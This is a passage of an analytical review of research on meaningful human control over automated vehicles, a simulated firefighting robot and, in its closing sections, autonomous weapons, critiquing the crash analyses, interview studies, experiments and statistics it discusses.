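Individual scores can miss responsibility that several agents share. If two parked vans both block a cyclist's only way out, removing just one changes nothing, so each van scores 0. The 2026 paper therefore applies the metric to groups.

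This could make tracing more precise, because an investigator would know which vehicle's behaviour to trace back to a person. But an agent can score on the metric without understanding or moral awareness, so a car with nobody inside can score as highly as a reckless driver. Engineers and managers get no score because they make no moves in the scene. An assessor would still have to find out whose decisions led to the car's behaviour and what those people understood. The score also depends on which move counts as expected, so a car that overtakes a cyclist illegally could look considerate or aggressive depending on whether the expected move comes from the traffic code or from what drivers usually do.

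## Evidence from crashes and interviews

Tracing a car's behaviour back to people requires evidence about real cars and the people who design and drive them. The Delft group used public crash records and interviews with Tesla drivers and with experts on automated vehicles. These studies report verdicts, counts and rankings instead of a single score for control.

### Two fatal crashes

Calvert and colleagues analysed three crashes of partly automated cars, two of them fatal. In Arizona in March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a pedestrian who was crossing a street with a bicycle. The software detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact and determined at 1.3 seconds that the car had to brake. Uber had disabled the software's emergency braking, so the software did not brake. Uber had also not designed the system to alert the operator, who was distracted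 and reacted in the last second.

| | Florida, May 2016 | Arizona, March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | A Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry on a rural highway, killing the Tesla's driver | An Uber test car hit a pedestrian on a city street, killing the pedestrian |
| What the car did | Its sensors missed the lorry; it neither warned nor braked | It detected the pedestrian but did not brake |
| What the driver did | No action on record; state unknown | Distracted; reacted less than a second before impact |
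| What the maker expected | Full attention from the driver at all times | An attentive operator who would step in if the system failed |
| Public records | A report by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA; the owner's manual | A preliminary report by the US accident investigator, NTSB |

Calvert and colleagues conclude that tracking failed in both crashes because everyone concerned had a strong reason to want the cars to brake. Investigators found that the Tesla had worked as designed and the Uber system had operated normally. The tracking condition still reveals the problem because it compares a car's behaviour with people's reasons rather than with the car's specification.

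Calvert and colleagues give two explanations of the Arizona failure. In their discussion, the software classified the pedestrian as an anomaly and ignored them. In their table of crash details, the software determined that the car had to brake, but the braking had been switched off. The difference matters for tracing because a classification error may surprise even the designers, whereas somebody at Uber chose to disable the braking. An investigator can find out who made that choice and what they expected the operator to do.

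The conclusion that tracing failed for both drivers and designers has weaker support. Calvert and colleagues require a driver to know what the system can do and to be able to use it in practice. They had no records of how well these drivers had been trained, and they did not know whether the driver in the Florida crash was paying attention. They relied mainly on general research showing that people monitor automation badly. That research makes it likely that these drivers could not do what the manufacturers expected, but it would support the same conclusion about almost any driver using a level 2 system. They add that the authorities that approve vehicles may also be responsible, especially in Europe, but they did not assess them.

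The third crash, in which a Tesla hit a parked police car in California in May 2018, shows how much the method depends on public records. The official report was still pending, so the researchers used police statements from the press. They list the automation's actions, the driver's state and the driver's actions as unknown, yet reach the same verdict as for the other two crashes. Without rules on crash reporting and data recording, the same information would be missing in every case.

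One well-documented crash can show that a car failed to respond to an important reason in those circumstances, but not how often this happens, because investigators never see the cases where a driver took over in time. Calvert and colleagues treat their three crashes as representative of cars at levels 1 to 3, but chose them for being serious and well publicised. By their own account, most reported crashes of automated vehicles happen below 10 mph and do little or no damage.

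Hindsight is another difficulty. After a crash, everybody knows which reason the car should have responded to, but a driver or designer had to consider thousands beforehand. Calvert and colleagues accept that a crash does not prove a loss of control, and that a person driving by hand might not have prevented these crashes either.

### Interviews with Tesla drivers

Researchers can avoid sampling only failures by interviewing people whose cars have mostly worked. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) draws on 103 semi-structured interviews with users of two level 2 systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta. These drivers used Autopilot, Tesla's standard driver assistance, mainly on highways. FSD Beta was a test version that could also make turns and follow a route through a city.

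Participants came from Tesla groups on Reddit, Facebook and other platforms, and from referrals by other participants. Tesla had already selected the FSD Beta users, partly by their safety scores, and had warned them that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". The sample therefore probably contains keener and more careful drivers than average, which makes their admitted lapses more telling.

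The interviews took place over Zoom and lasted 78 minutes on average. Participants worked through the questions themselves while the interviewer mostly listened. The researchers excluded four interviews in German to avoid translation errors, which left 99.

Nobody had written the questions to measure meaningful human control. The same interviews had already served *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), and they covered such matters as where drivers put their hands, eyes and feet. Suryana and colleagues therefore had to look for evidence of control in answers to other questions. They used these criteria:

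| Condition | Person | What counted as meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Manufacturer | The feature behaves as Tesla describes it |
| Tracking | Driver | The driver expresses a feeling of safety or trust |
| Tracing: knowledge | Driver | The driver stays alert and keeps both hands on the wheel |
| Tracing: capability | Driver | The driver is ready to correct the car |
| Tracing: moral awareness | Driver | The driver accepts responsibility for operating the car |

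For tracking, the researchers considered four safety features: emergency braking, collision warnings, blind spot monitoring and lane keeping. A program searched the transcripts for pairs of words such as "emergency" and "braking", or their synonyms, within 20 words of each other. The researchers then rated each passage as positive or negative on both tracking criteria. For tracing, they grouped the answers to a few specific questions into themes and kept every theme that at least five drivers mentioned.

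### Feeling safe and being tracked

For blind spot monitoring and lane keeping, over 80% of mentions were positive on both criteria. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. Some drivers said these features had prevented a crash. Others described "phantom braking" for obstacles that did not exist, or a car that would have driven over a piece of wood at highway speed if the driver had not taken control.

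A feature could also work as described and still leave the driver uneasy. One driver felt the car passed too close to parked cars during lane keeping, and another complained of warnings about a car turning some 200 metres ahead. There was no passage in which a feature fell short of Tesla's description but the driver felt safe.

That last result is less clear-cut than it looks, because both ratings come from the same driver's account, and somebody who describes a failure is usually complaining about it. For the comparison with Tesla's description, the researchers used a version of Tesla's website from October 2024, but the interviews took place before September 2023, so they may have judged older software by a newer description.

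An earlier analysis of the same interviews did find drivers who felt safe when the car let them down. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, looked at driving tasks instead of safety features. They judged whether the car had accelerated, braked, changed lanes or kept its lane as the driver wanted, and how the driver felt about it. Added up over the four tasks, the number of passages was:

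| What the driver expressed | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Drivers who felt unsafe always described a tracking failure, meaning that the car had not done what they wanted. About a quarter of the passages about feeling safe also described one. Some drivers felt safe despite a failure because they could easily intervene. One kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking, and another braked manually when the car was slow to stop at a sign.

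Other drivers concluded that the car's choices were better than their own. One was impressed when it moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be. The researchers classified this as a failure of tracking because the driver had not expected the manoeuvre. On the proximity scale, however, the manoeuvre may have served the driver's more distal reason, to arrive sooner, at the expense of a more proximal one. A classification that allows only one reason per manoeuvre cannot record this trade-off.

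In their abstract, Suryana and colleagues write that low trust and a feeling of danger always followed when the car failed to make an expected manoeuvre in a dangerous situation. One of their examples contradicts this. A driver who had to brake for a long lorry turning into the lane still described being comfortable and relaxed.

The 13 passages are a problem for the 2025 study, which uses perceived safety and trust to measure whether the car tracks the driver's expectations. Under that rule, a driver who feels safe while correcting the car's late braking would count as successful tracking. The two analyses used different search words and cover different behaviour, so their counts need not match, but the earlier one gives good reason not to treat a feeling of safety as evidence of tracking. A feeling of danger is more informative, although the zero in the table may partly reflect how people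 tell stories about frightening events.

### Hands on the wheel

In the interview evidence on tracing, 39 drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel, 13 mentioned keeping one hand there, and another 16 said it depended on which system was driving. Differences between systems were also the most common theme in answers about staying alert (26 drivers) and being ready to intervene (28). Drivers watched FSD Beta closely because they expected mistakes, and relaxed with Autopilot. One driver described resting both hands underneath the wheel on the highway and jiggling it whenever a prompt appeared.

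Suryana and colleagues conclude that drivers become less prepared to intervene as their confidence grows. In a proposition accompanying his dissertation, Suryana goes further, arguing that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. The interviews support the idea that drivers become less vigilant when they stop perceiving a hazard, but not that they feel less responsible. Some drivers who had stopped paying full attention still insisted that a crash would be their fault, and one expected that blaming Autopilot in court would fail.

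The criterion for knowledge, which relies on the position of drivers' hands, is the weakest part of the tracing assessment. A driver can hold the wheel with both hands without understanding what the car can do. The interviewers had asked questions that test understanding, such as whether Autopilot makes the car autonomous and whether it has any safety issues, and the answers would have been better evidence.

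The evidence on moral awareness is also limited. Nineteen drivers agreed that they had to maintain control and responsibility, and this was the only theme reported. Because the researchers dropped themes with fewer than five mentions, up to four drivers could have held Tesla partly responsible without the results showing it. The question is missing from the published list, and the researchers inferred its wording from participants who read it aloud.

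The researchers conclude that Autopilot and FSD Beta "do not fully satisfy" the requirements of meaningful human control. Tracking failed in bad weather, on poor roads and in emergencies, and tracing failed because drivers followed the safety instructions selectively. They also judge parts of the systems partly successful.

This is a believable description of those drivers and cars, but a system needs only a small shortfall to be judged "not fully" under control. Another of Suryana's propositions is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". If so, every system would get the same verdict, and a regulator would need to know how far each one fell short. The study sets no threshold for the shortfall.

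The conclusion about tracing is also narrow, because the researchers assessed only drivers, although someone other than the driver can satisfy the condition. They chose drivers because Tesla assigns responsibility to them. They therefore let the manufacturer's own instructions determine whom they assessed, and did not check whether anyone at Tesla would have satisfied the condition.

No second researcher coded the passages independently, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. One case suggests that a second coder might have disagreed with some ratings. Lane keeping held a car in a turning lane and drove straight on. The paper says the feature was still functioning as intended, but rates it as falling short of Tesla's description.

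All the findings about the cars concern software from before September 2023, when FSD Beta was available only in the United States and Canada, so they don't show how often Tesla's current software brakes for phantom obstacles. The findings about drivers may apply for longer, though not exactly as they stand. If people supervise less as they trust the software more, better software could improve tracking but worsen tracing.

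Interviews record what drivers perceived and remembered, so the authors recommend combining them with vehicle data. A later simulator study, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026), measured behaviour directly.

### What experts wanted from a car behind a cyclist

The Tesla studies assessed tracking mostly in terms of safety. For the second chapter of his dissertation, Suryana interviewed 18 experts about the full range of reasons an automated car should respond to. Twelve worked in academia and six in industry, and they came from the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. Their fields included motion planning, ethics, law and traffic psychology.

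He and his co-authors derived 13 categories of reasons from the experts' answers, including rule compliance, fairness, comfort and the handover of control. No new category appeared after the fourteenth interview, so more experts of the same kind would probably have added little, though cyclists or police officers might have added more.

The researchers also sorted the reasons into four levels close to those of the proximity scale, and this time they checked whether coders agreed. Cohen's kappa was 0.77 for one pair of coders on moral reasons and 0.62 for one pair on tactical reasons. It was only 0.11 to 0.22 for strategic reasons and 0.00 to 0.18 for operational reasons, which is little or no better than chance. The coders then discussed their differences until they agreed.

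Kappa can be low for a rare category even when coders agree on most cases, which may partly explain the result for the "operational" category. But these coders knew the theory well and worked from the same list. If they could not independently agree on which reasons are strategic, a tracking score that depends on a reason's level would vary with who assigned the level. They later agreed on a usable classification, but this does not show that another team would reach the same one.

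The experts then watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist who was travelling at half the car's speed. Double yellow lines prohibited crossing into the other lane, which was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting. Asked what would happen next, the experts disagreed:

- **The car will follow.** Its makers have programmed it to obey the law, and staying behind avoids a risky manoeuvre.
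- **The driver will take over and overtake.** People are impatient, and one expert thought that waiting behind a cyclist with the other lane empty would look "stupid".
- **The car should overtake.** Waiting disrupts traffic, frustrates drivers and makes the cyclist uncomfortable.
- **The car should follow.** Only one expert, a specialist in the legal side of automated vehicles, took this position.

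Some experts cited safety as a reason to avoid the oncoming lane, while others cited it as a reason to keep traffic moving steadily. A person who knows only that a car "responds to safety" therefore cannot predict which manoeuvre it will make.

The question was about what *would* happen, and only some experts volunteered a view on what *should* happen. The dissertation cites six of them in favour of overtaking, a fairly small basis for the reference answer in *CARE-Drive*.

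Suryana also asked the experts to rank three people by whose intentions mattered most. The passenger wanted to be on time, the cyclist wanted a safe distance, and the policymaker wanted everyone to keep to their lanes for safety. One expert refused, arguing that legal and safety obligations are not preferences to trade off. The other 17 answered as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
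| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Policymaker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's sample policy favours the more distal reason in a conflict, so it would have put the policymaker first. Most experts instead put the cyclist first because cyclists are vulnerable, and those who preferred the policymaker appealed to the rule of law. This is further evidence that how close a reason is to the behaviour does not determine how important it is. The passenger's poor result is less informative, since the question set punctuality against two people's concern for safety.

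From these answers, Suryana derives a principle for the cyclist case. The safety of vulnerable road users comes first. The car should obey the law by default, but may depart from it if safety is fully maintained and the purpose is the public good rather than the passenger's convenience. He says the principle reflects only the views of mostly Western experts. It is a reasonable starting point for a tracking test, although experts, like legislatures, can be wrong about which reasons apply.

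The principle also leaves the choice of manoeuvre open, because a car can protect the cyclist by dropping back or by passing with a wide gap. Which is safer depends on how far ahead the road is clear, and the description of the video was ambiguous about that. It said no safe passing zone was visible but the opposite lane was empty. Some experts may therefore have had the same values and disagreed only about whether the car had room to pass. Showing them the same scene with a long clear view and then with a blind bend would help separate disagreements about values from disagreements about the road.

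## Experiments with drivers and operators

In an experiment, researchers can set up the events they measure, which crash reports and interviews do not allow. They can make the automation fail on purpose, record what the person does and ask about it a minute later. Two teams at Delft have done this, one with drivers and the other with people supervising a firefighting robot.

### Four properties and seven statements

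Tracking and tracing are too abstract to put to a driver directly. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had proposed four more concrete properties for designers to work on, which they reached by brainstorming across disciplines:

1. **A moral operational design domain.** Designers specify where the system can work and also where it ought to. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but that isn't an acceptable use of it.
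2. **Compatible representations.** People and automation need matching pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. If the driver thinks the car is in charge while the software assumes the driver is, nobody is driving.
3. **Ability and authority.** A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority over the system, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A driver who may grab the wheel at any time but has stopped following the traffic has authority without ability.
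4. **Links between actions and people.** Whoever makes a morally significant decision about the system should be aware of their responsibility at that moment (the forward link). After any outcome, others should be able to identify the decisions that led to it (the backward link).

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the last property requires more than the original tracing condition. An engineer who understands a braking system and accepts responsibility for it satisfies tracing, but the backward link is still missing if the company kept no record of who set the braking limits.

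George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, turned three of the properties into statements that drivers rated from 1 to 10 after each drive:

| Statement, in short | Property |
|---|---|
| I had sufficient control over the car | Ability and authority |
| The car understood my intentions | Compatible representations |
| I understood the car's behaviour | Compatible representations |
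| The car and I worked towards the same goal | Compatible representations |
| I felt responsible for the driving task | Links between actions and people |
| I felt safe | None; added because safety affects judgements of control |
| I trusted the car | None; added for the same reason |

George and colleagues left out the moral operational design domain because it was identical for both kinds of automation they compared. Their list of statements covers the other properties only partly. The statement about responsibility concerns the forward link, and only for the driver, while the statement about control measures whether drivers felt they had enough of it. The researchers present the list as an example of how to measure some aspects of the properties, and kept it short because drivers had to complete it eight times.

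### A car that steers at a motorcyclist

The 24 participants were students and researchers from Delft, aged 23 to 36. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel with motors that could push back. They drove along 1.4 km of winding rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, without pedals, and had to overtake nine slower vehicles while avoiding five oncoming ones. A drive took less than two minutes. After some practice, everyone did one drive by hand and eight with automation, four in each of two modes:

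- In **haptic shared control**, the driver and the automation turn the wheel at the same time. The driver feels the automation's force and can yield to it or push against it.
- In **traded control**, one of them steers at a time. If the driver turned the wheel with a torque (turning force) above 0.2 newton metres, the automation let go. It gradually took over again once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for more than a second.

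In both modes, the automation followed a recorded path. Once in every automated drive, that path would take the car into a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. This was a silent failure, meaning that the automation did not alert the driver to the error. The motorcyclist's position changed from drive to drive. The researchers had warned participants that the system was still in development and told them, "You need to intervene when it behaves unsafely."

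George and colleagues predicted how eight measures of behaviour would differ between the modes. They also measured the time spent in the oncoming lane, but made no prediction about it. The differences below are in standard deviations, which puts seconds and torques on a common scale. A positive number means a higher value in traded control.

| Measure | What it records | Predicted for shared control | Traded minus shared |
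|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Delay before the driver responds to the swerve | Shorter | **1.33** |
| Torque conflict | How hard driver and automation push against each other | Lower | −0.10 |
| Maximum torque | The driver's strongest turn of the wheel | Lower | **0.57** |
| Steering reversals | Changes of steering direction per second | Fewer | 0.00 |
| Jerk | How abruptly the car's acceleration changes | Lower | −0.10 |
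| Time to collision | The least time left before hitting the motorcyclist | Longer | **−0.35** |
| Takeovers | How often the driver overrides the automation | More | **−1.37** |
| Path deviation | Distance from the automation's recorded path | Greater | −0.10 |
| Overtaking time | Time spent in the oncoming lane | No prediction | 0.46 |

The four predictions in bold held. With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, used less force, kept a larger margin to the motorcyclist and intervened more often. The evidence is weakest for time to collision (p = 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur in 3% of experiments if the modes did not differ). An earlier version of the analysis, in Suryana's dissertation, used a stricter threshold because it tested eight predictions at once, and the time-to-collision result did not meet it.

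Two of the large differences may come partly from how the researchers defined the measures. In traded control, they counted a takeover when the driver's torque passed the threshold, but in shared control they counted one whenever the driver and the automation began to push against each other. They also used a different sign in each mode to identify the driver's first response. Someone who rests a firm hand on the wheel in shared control could therefore be counted as taking over many times without meaning to. Applying one definition to both modes, such as one based on the driver's own torque, would show how much of the differences remains.

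Drivers also rated shared control higher on five of the seven statements. The estimated gap was 1.17 points for safety, 1.03 for sufficient control, 0.85 for understanding the car, 0.79 for working together and 0.68 for trust. Their ratings did not clearly differ on whether the car understood them or how responsible they felt. These comparisons were exploratory, because George and colleagues had made no predictions about them.

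The regression also holds reaction time, takeovers and the other measures constant, even though the mode itself changed several of them, so the gaps are not simple differences between average ratings. For sufficient control, adding those indirect effects back from the published coefficients reduces the gap from 1.03 to roughly 0.7 points. Shared control still rates higher, but less clearly. A designer choosing between the modes would want to know this overall gap.

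### Fifteen predicted links, one confirmed

The main purpose of the experiment was to find out whether behaviour could stand in for the ratings. If it could, a car might monitor its driver's sense of control without asking. George and colleagues predicted 15 links and tested them with regressions that give each driver their own baseline. The coefficient β is the change in a rating when a measure rises by one standard deviation:

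| Rating | Predicted to fall as these rise (β) | Predicted to rise with these (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient control | Reaction time (**0.24**), maximum torque (0.04), steering reversals (−0.18), jerk (−0.15) | Time to collision (0.03) |
| Car understood me | Torque conflict (**−0.34**), takeovers (−0.02) | |
| I understood the car | Torque conflict (−0.13), steering reversals (−0.04) | |
| Working together | Torque conflict (−0.11), maximum torque (−0.08), steering reversals (0.06), takeovers (−0.18) | |
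| Responsible | | Takeovers (0.18), path deviation (−0.02) |

Only the link between torque conflict and "the car understood me" was confirmed (p = 0.001). Reaction time had a significant link with sufficient control, but in the wrong direction (p = 0.01). The other 13 were not significant. With 24 drivers, some real links may have been too weak to detect. (For takeovers and responsibility, the paper prints p = 0.90, which doesn't fit a coefficient of 0.18. Coefficients of that size elsewhere in the table have p-values between 0.09 and 0.17, so it may be a misprint for 0.09.)

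The confirmed link is plausible, since drivers are unlikely to feel that a car recognises what they want when the wheel pushes against them, but it is modest. If the ratings entered the regression as raw points, as the published plots suggest, an increase of one standard deviation in conflict was associated with a rating about a third of a point lower out of ten. When the researchers analysed the modes separately, the coefficient was −0.44 for traded control and −0.04 for shared control. They did not test whether this difference was statistically significant, but a manufacturer of shared control systems should not rely on the link yet.

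As George and colleagues point out, the car did not understand the driver. Its software followed the same recorded path whatever the driver intended. A high rating therefore meant that the path happened to suit the driver or that the wheel gave way easily. Fitting weaker motors would probably raise the rating without making the software any more responsive to the driver's reasons. As a measure of tracking, the rating has the same weakness as the feeling of safety in the Tesla interviews.

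### Why would slow reactions feel like control?

George and colleagues had expected drivers who intervened quickly to feel more in control, but found the opposite. They consider complacency as an explanation, in which a driver who feels in control relaxes and reacts late. They reject it because drivers in shared control both felt more in control and reacted faster. This comparison between modes does not rule complacency out, because the regression already takes the mode into account and its coefficient therefore describes drives within the same mode. A driver could well be more complacent on some drives than on others while shared control speeds up everyone's reactions.

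Their preferred explanation is that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which gives a stronger sense of having done something. If so, maximum torque should also correlate with a feeling of control, but that correlation was close to zero. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the maximum torque may have occurred at some other point in the drive.

A third possible explanation is chance. If none of the 15 links existed and the tests were independent, at least one would still be significant at the 5% level about half the time. The p-value of 0.01 does not pass the stricter thresholds in Suryana's dissertation, whereas the result for torque conflict does. It would therefore be premature to conclude that late reactions make drivers feel in control. It is safer to conclude that the experiment does not support using quick reactions as a sign that a driver *feels* in control,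 though they may still be a good sign that the driver *has* control.

The exploratory results need even more caution, because George and colleagues chose not to correct for the number of tests, preferring some false positives to missing a link worth following up. Nine measures and seven ratings, analysed for both modes together and for each separately, gave 189 coefficients. Sixteen were significant, when chance alone would produce about nine. In one of the 16, drivers in shared control felt more in control when they fought the wheel more (β = 0.39). This link may be real, but a new experiment would have to test it.

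### What the drivers wrote

After the last drive, participants described moments when they had or lacked control, understanding and responsibility. They felt in control when they could always reach the wheel and easily override the car. They lost that feeling when they felt forces against their intention or had to readjust after an abrupt takeover. They felt understood when the car seemed to anticipate an overtaking manoeuvre, and misunderstood when it returned to its lane too early. Light pressure on the wheel helped them understand what the car was about to do, but strong pressure hindered them.

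How responsible drivers felt depended more on the situation. Some felt more responsible because they did not trust the car or were overtaking, and less responsible on a straight, quiet road. One driver felt less responsible because the car could have finished the manoeuvre without help, and also when the wheel forced certain moves in shared control. Average responsibility ratings were fairly high in both modes, though everyone had just been told in the instructions that intervening was their job.

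Two coders sorted the answers and initially agreed on 38 of 57 factors. Cohen's kappa was −0.20, but kappa is unreliable in cases like this one, where the coders never agreed that a factor was absent. They settled their differences by discussion and ended with 47 factors.

The written answers mostly concern particular moments, whereas most of the behavioural measures were totals, averages or maximums over a whole drive. George and colleagues reasonably suggest that this may be why so many of the predicted links were not found, and they recommend analysing single events. However, two of their measures, reaction time and time to collision, already covered a single event, the swerve at the motorcyclist. Neither had the predicted link with sufficient control, so the advantage of event-level measures is still a hypothesis.

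Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to real cars. The sample was small, young and academic, and many participants had little experience of automated driving. Participants were in no danger and could not brake. Every automated drive also contained a failure, so by the third or fourth drive participants had good reason to expect another. Drivers of level 2 cars may go for months without a serious error, and their attention lapses over that time. The reaction times in both modes were therefore probably faster than they would be on the road.

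### Why behaviour alone cannot show tracing

Suryana's dissertation concludes that telemetry (the data a vehicle records about its motion and its driver's inputs) can capture parts of tracking, but that behaviour alone is not enough to infer tracing. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the failure of two measures to predict how responsible 24 people felt does not show that no measure could. The conclusion is still right, because it follows from the definitions.

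Tracking concerns how a system's behaviour varies with people's reasons. Telemetry records the behaviour and also contains traces of one kind of reason, since a driver who pulls the wheel left presumably intends to go left. If the automation keeps pushing right, the telemetry shows a failure to respond to the driver's most proximal reason. This is only part of tracking, because the telemetry does not show why the driver wanted to go left, what the motorcyclist or the road authority wanted, or who was right. For example, a car that resists a driver who is about to hit somebody produces plenty of torque conflict while serving a more distal reason.

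Tracing concerns what a person understands about the system and their own responsibility. Two drivers might swerve away from the motorcyclist at the same instant and with the same force. One knows that the car sometimes overlooks motorcycles and accepts that she would be responsible for a collision. The other is startled and believes that the manufacturer is liable for whatever the car does. Only the first driver satisfies the tracing condition, but their telemetry is identical. More precise sensors would not distinguish them, because the difference lies in what they know and accept.

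The person who satisfies the tracing condition may also be an engineer, who does not appear in the steering data. A company's records of who approved which limit could link the system's behavior back to a person, but they would not show whether that person understood what their approval meant.

Behaviour can still be evidence about tracing, though it is better at showing that the condition fails than that it is met. A driver who misses the swerve every time probably lacks the ability that tracing requires, whatever they write on the questionnaire. In the focus group on firefighting robots, the experts told Verhagen and colleagues that they would want to know why an operator had failed to intervene. If she was overloaded, the designers had asked too much of her, but if she was inexperienced, training might help. The experts also warned that a good outcome doesn't prove meaningful control and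 a bad one doesn't disprove it, because a person fully in control can make a mistake.

The dissertation, by contrast, overstates its findings when it describes the behavioural measures as closely linked to drivers' perceived control and understanding, since only one of 15 links was confirmed. The drivers' ratings are not sufficient evidence on their own either. A driver can feel responsible without understanding the car, and nobody checked whether the drivers who said they understood it actually did.

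### Supervising a firefighting robot

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025), 72 participants supervised a simulated robot that searched a burning building with 14 offices for victims. During each task, the robot faced decisions such as whether to evacuate someone or put out the fire first, and whether to send in firefighters. It predicted how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6, then assigned the less sensitive ones to itself and the rest to the participant, who could reassign any of them.

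Each participant worked with two robots. The less autonomous one handed the participant every decision with a predicted sensitivity above 3.5, and the more autonomous one only those above 5. In an earlier survey of 54 people, respondents became uncomfortable with a machine deciding at about 4.2, so the researchers set one robot's threshold below that point and the other's above it. Participants trusted both robots. A third of the participants received a basic explanation of each allocation. Another third also saw which features had raised or lowered the predicted sensitivity, and the rest saw the possible consequences of each option.

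The researchers adapted the evaluation cascade, using five part-scores scaled from 0 to 1:

| Part-score | How they measured it | Share of cases in which it was the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Ratings of the control participants experienced | 19% |
| Involvement | Questions about the fire and the victims during pauses | 19% |
| Understanding of the robot | Questions about the robot's behaviour during pauses | 39% |
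| Interaction with the robot | Share of correct decisions to intervene or not | 10% |
| Understanding of responsibility | Ratings of their own and the robot's moral responsibility | 12% |

Each participant's final score was the lowest of their five scores. The method therefore avoids the fault in the published cascade, which can combine one person's understanding with another's sense of responsibility. It also tests understanding with questions that have right and wrong answers, which gives it evidence that George and colleagues lacked.

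Those questions revealed a good deal of misunderstanding of the robot, which was the most common reason for a low final score. When asked afterwards, only 38 of the 72 participants had noticed how the two robots differed, although one passed on 71% of the decisions and the other 19%. Asking participants to rate the statement "I understood the robot" might well have missed this misunderstanding.

Participants had more meaningful control over the less autonomous robot. When all 144 final scores were ranked, the scores for this robot had an average rank of 79, against 66 for the other robot (p < 0.05). The type of explanation had no significant effect on the score.

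Part of the robot effect may come from how the researchers scored interaction. The less autonomous robot passed every decision above 3.5 to the participant, so it never kept one above 4.2 that the participant should have taken back. A participant who did nothing would have earned full marks for interaction with this robot. With the more autonomous robot, doing nothing counted as a miss whenever a decision fell between 4.2 and 5, so interaction was the lowest part-score in 19% of cases with that robot and 1% with the other. A design that leaves less room for error has a real advantage, but full marks for doing nothing don't show that a person exercised control.

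Taking the lowest of five scores also assumes that the scores are comparable. If the researchers had written harder questions about the robot, understanding would have been the lowest score more often, and every affected participant would have appeared to have less control. The 39% therefore depends partly on how hard the quiz was. Comparing the two robots is safer, provided the questions about each were equally hard. The responsibility score averages how responsible participants held themselves and how responsible they held the robot. This makes sense only if the second answer is reversed, because otherwise blaming the robot would raise the score.

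Participants who saw explanations of the possible consequences took more decisions back from the robot, especially the sensitive ones. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that these participants took on greater moral responsibility, and Verhagen's dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, repeats the claim. However, participants might also have taken decisions back because they distrusted the robot or wanted a better result. The researchers interviewed 22 participants about their reasons. Five of those who had seen the consequences mentioned human control and responsibility, but another five mentioned the robot's capability and whether its decisions matched their own views.

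## Rebuilding the metrics for a weapon system

None of the studies so far assessed a weapon. The firefighting robot study comes closest, because the robot's supervisors made decisions about other people's lives, but nobody in the burning building was a legitimate target. To score a weapon, an assessor would have to replace the driver with a chain of people from designer to operator, the traffic code with the laws of war, and the other road users with civilians and enemies. The assessor would also have to decide what counts as part of the weapon system.

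### What belongs to the weapon

Unlike a car, which is fairly self-contained, a weapon may get its targets from someone else's drone through someone else's software. In September 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva adopted a working description of lethal autonomous weapons that reflects this difficulty. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without an operator's intervention.

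An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the components to be "functionally integrated". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari's post on the international law blog EJIL:Talk!, illustrates the difference with the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the older wording would have excluded the station. The new wording could include much looser networks, in which a different sensor finds the target each time. The group's chair maintained that the two wordings mean the same thing.

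If the network changes from one attack to the next, so does the list of people to rate. The analyst who supplies the picture in one attack may know the munition well, while the analyst on the next shift may never have heard of it. An assessor would need to specify the network's configuration before scoring it.

According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair also told delegates that a system's capabilities matter, not what its makers designed it for. A munition that can strike on its own therefore seems to fit the description even if its operator normally confirms every target. People have quite different control in these two modes, so each needs its own score.

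### A military proximity scale

The proximity scale transfers fairly easily, since armed forces already divide decisions by level. One level is the *weapon review*, a state's legal examination of a new weapon before use, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of the protocol's parties. Another is *commander's intent*, which is what a commander wants an operation to achieve. A third is the *rules of engagement*, a military's orders on when and how force may be used.

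The table applies the scale to a loitering munition, a weapon that waits over an area and then strikes. As with the car, each reason needs a contrasting case.

| Position | Agent | Reason | Behaviour that would count as tracking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most distal | States, through humanitarian law | Civilians must not be targets | The munition spares a bus in civilian use; it could strike the bus while troops were using it |
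| Distal | Government, through policy | A person should confirm each target | It waits for confirmation; it would not wait if the policy did not require it |
| Distal | Procurement officials and legal reviewers | The weapon should work only in conditions that tests have covered | It does not arm outside those conditions; it does inside them |
| Intermediate | Commander | Stop the rocket fire on a town | It searches for rocket launchers; it would stop searching if the commander no longer needed the attack |
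| Intermediate | Whoever issues the rules of engagement | No strikes near the hospital | It ignores a launcher beside the hospital; it would strike the same launcher in an open field |
| Most proximal | Operator | Call off this strike | It breaks off on command; otherwise it continues |

Procurement has a row because officials decide so much at that stage. A note from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) published with its meeting papers, describes procurement as the phase when officials specify how people and machine will interact and lawyers review the weapon.

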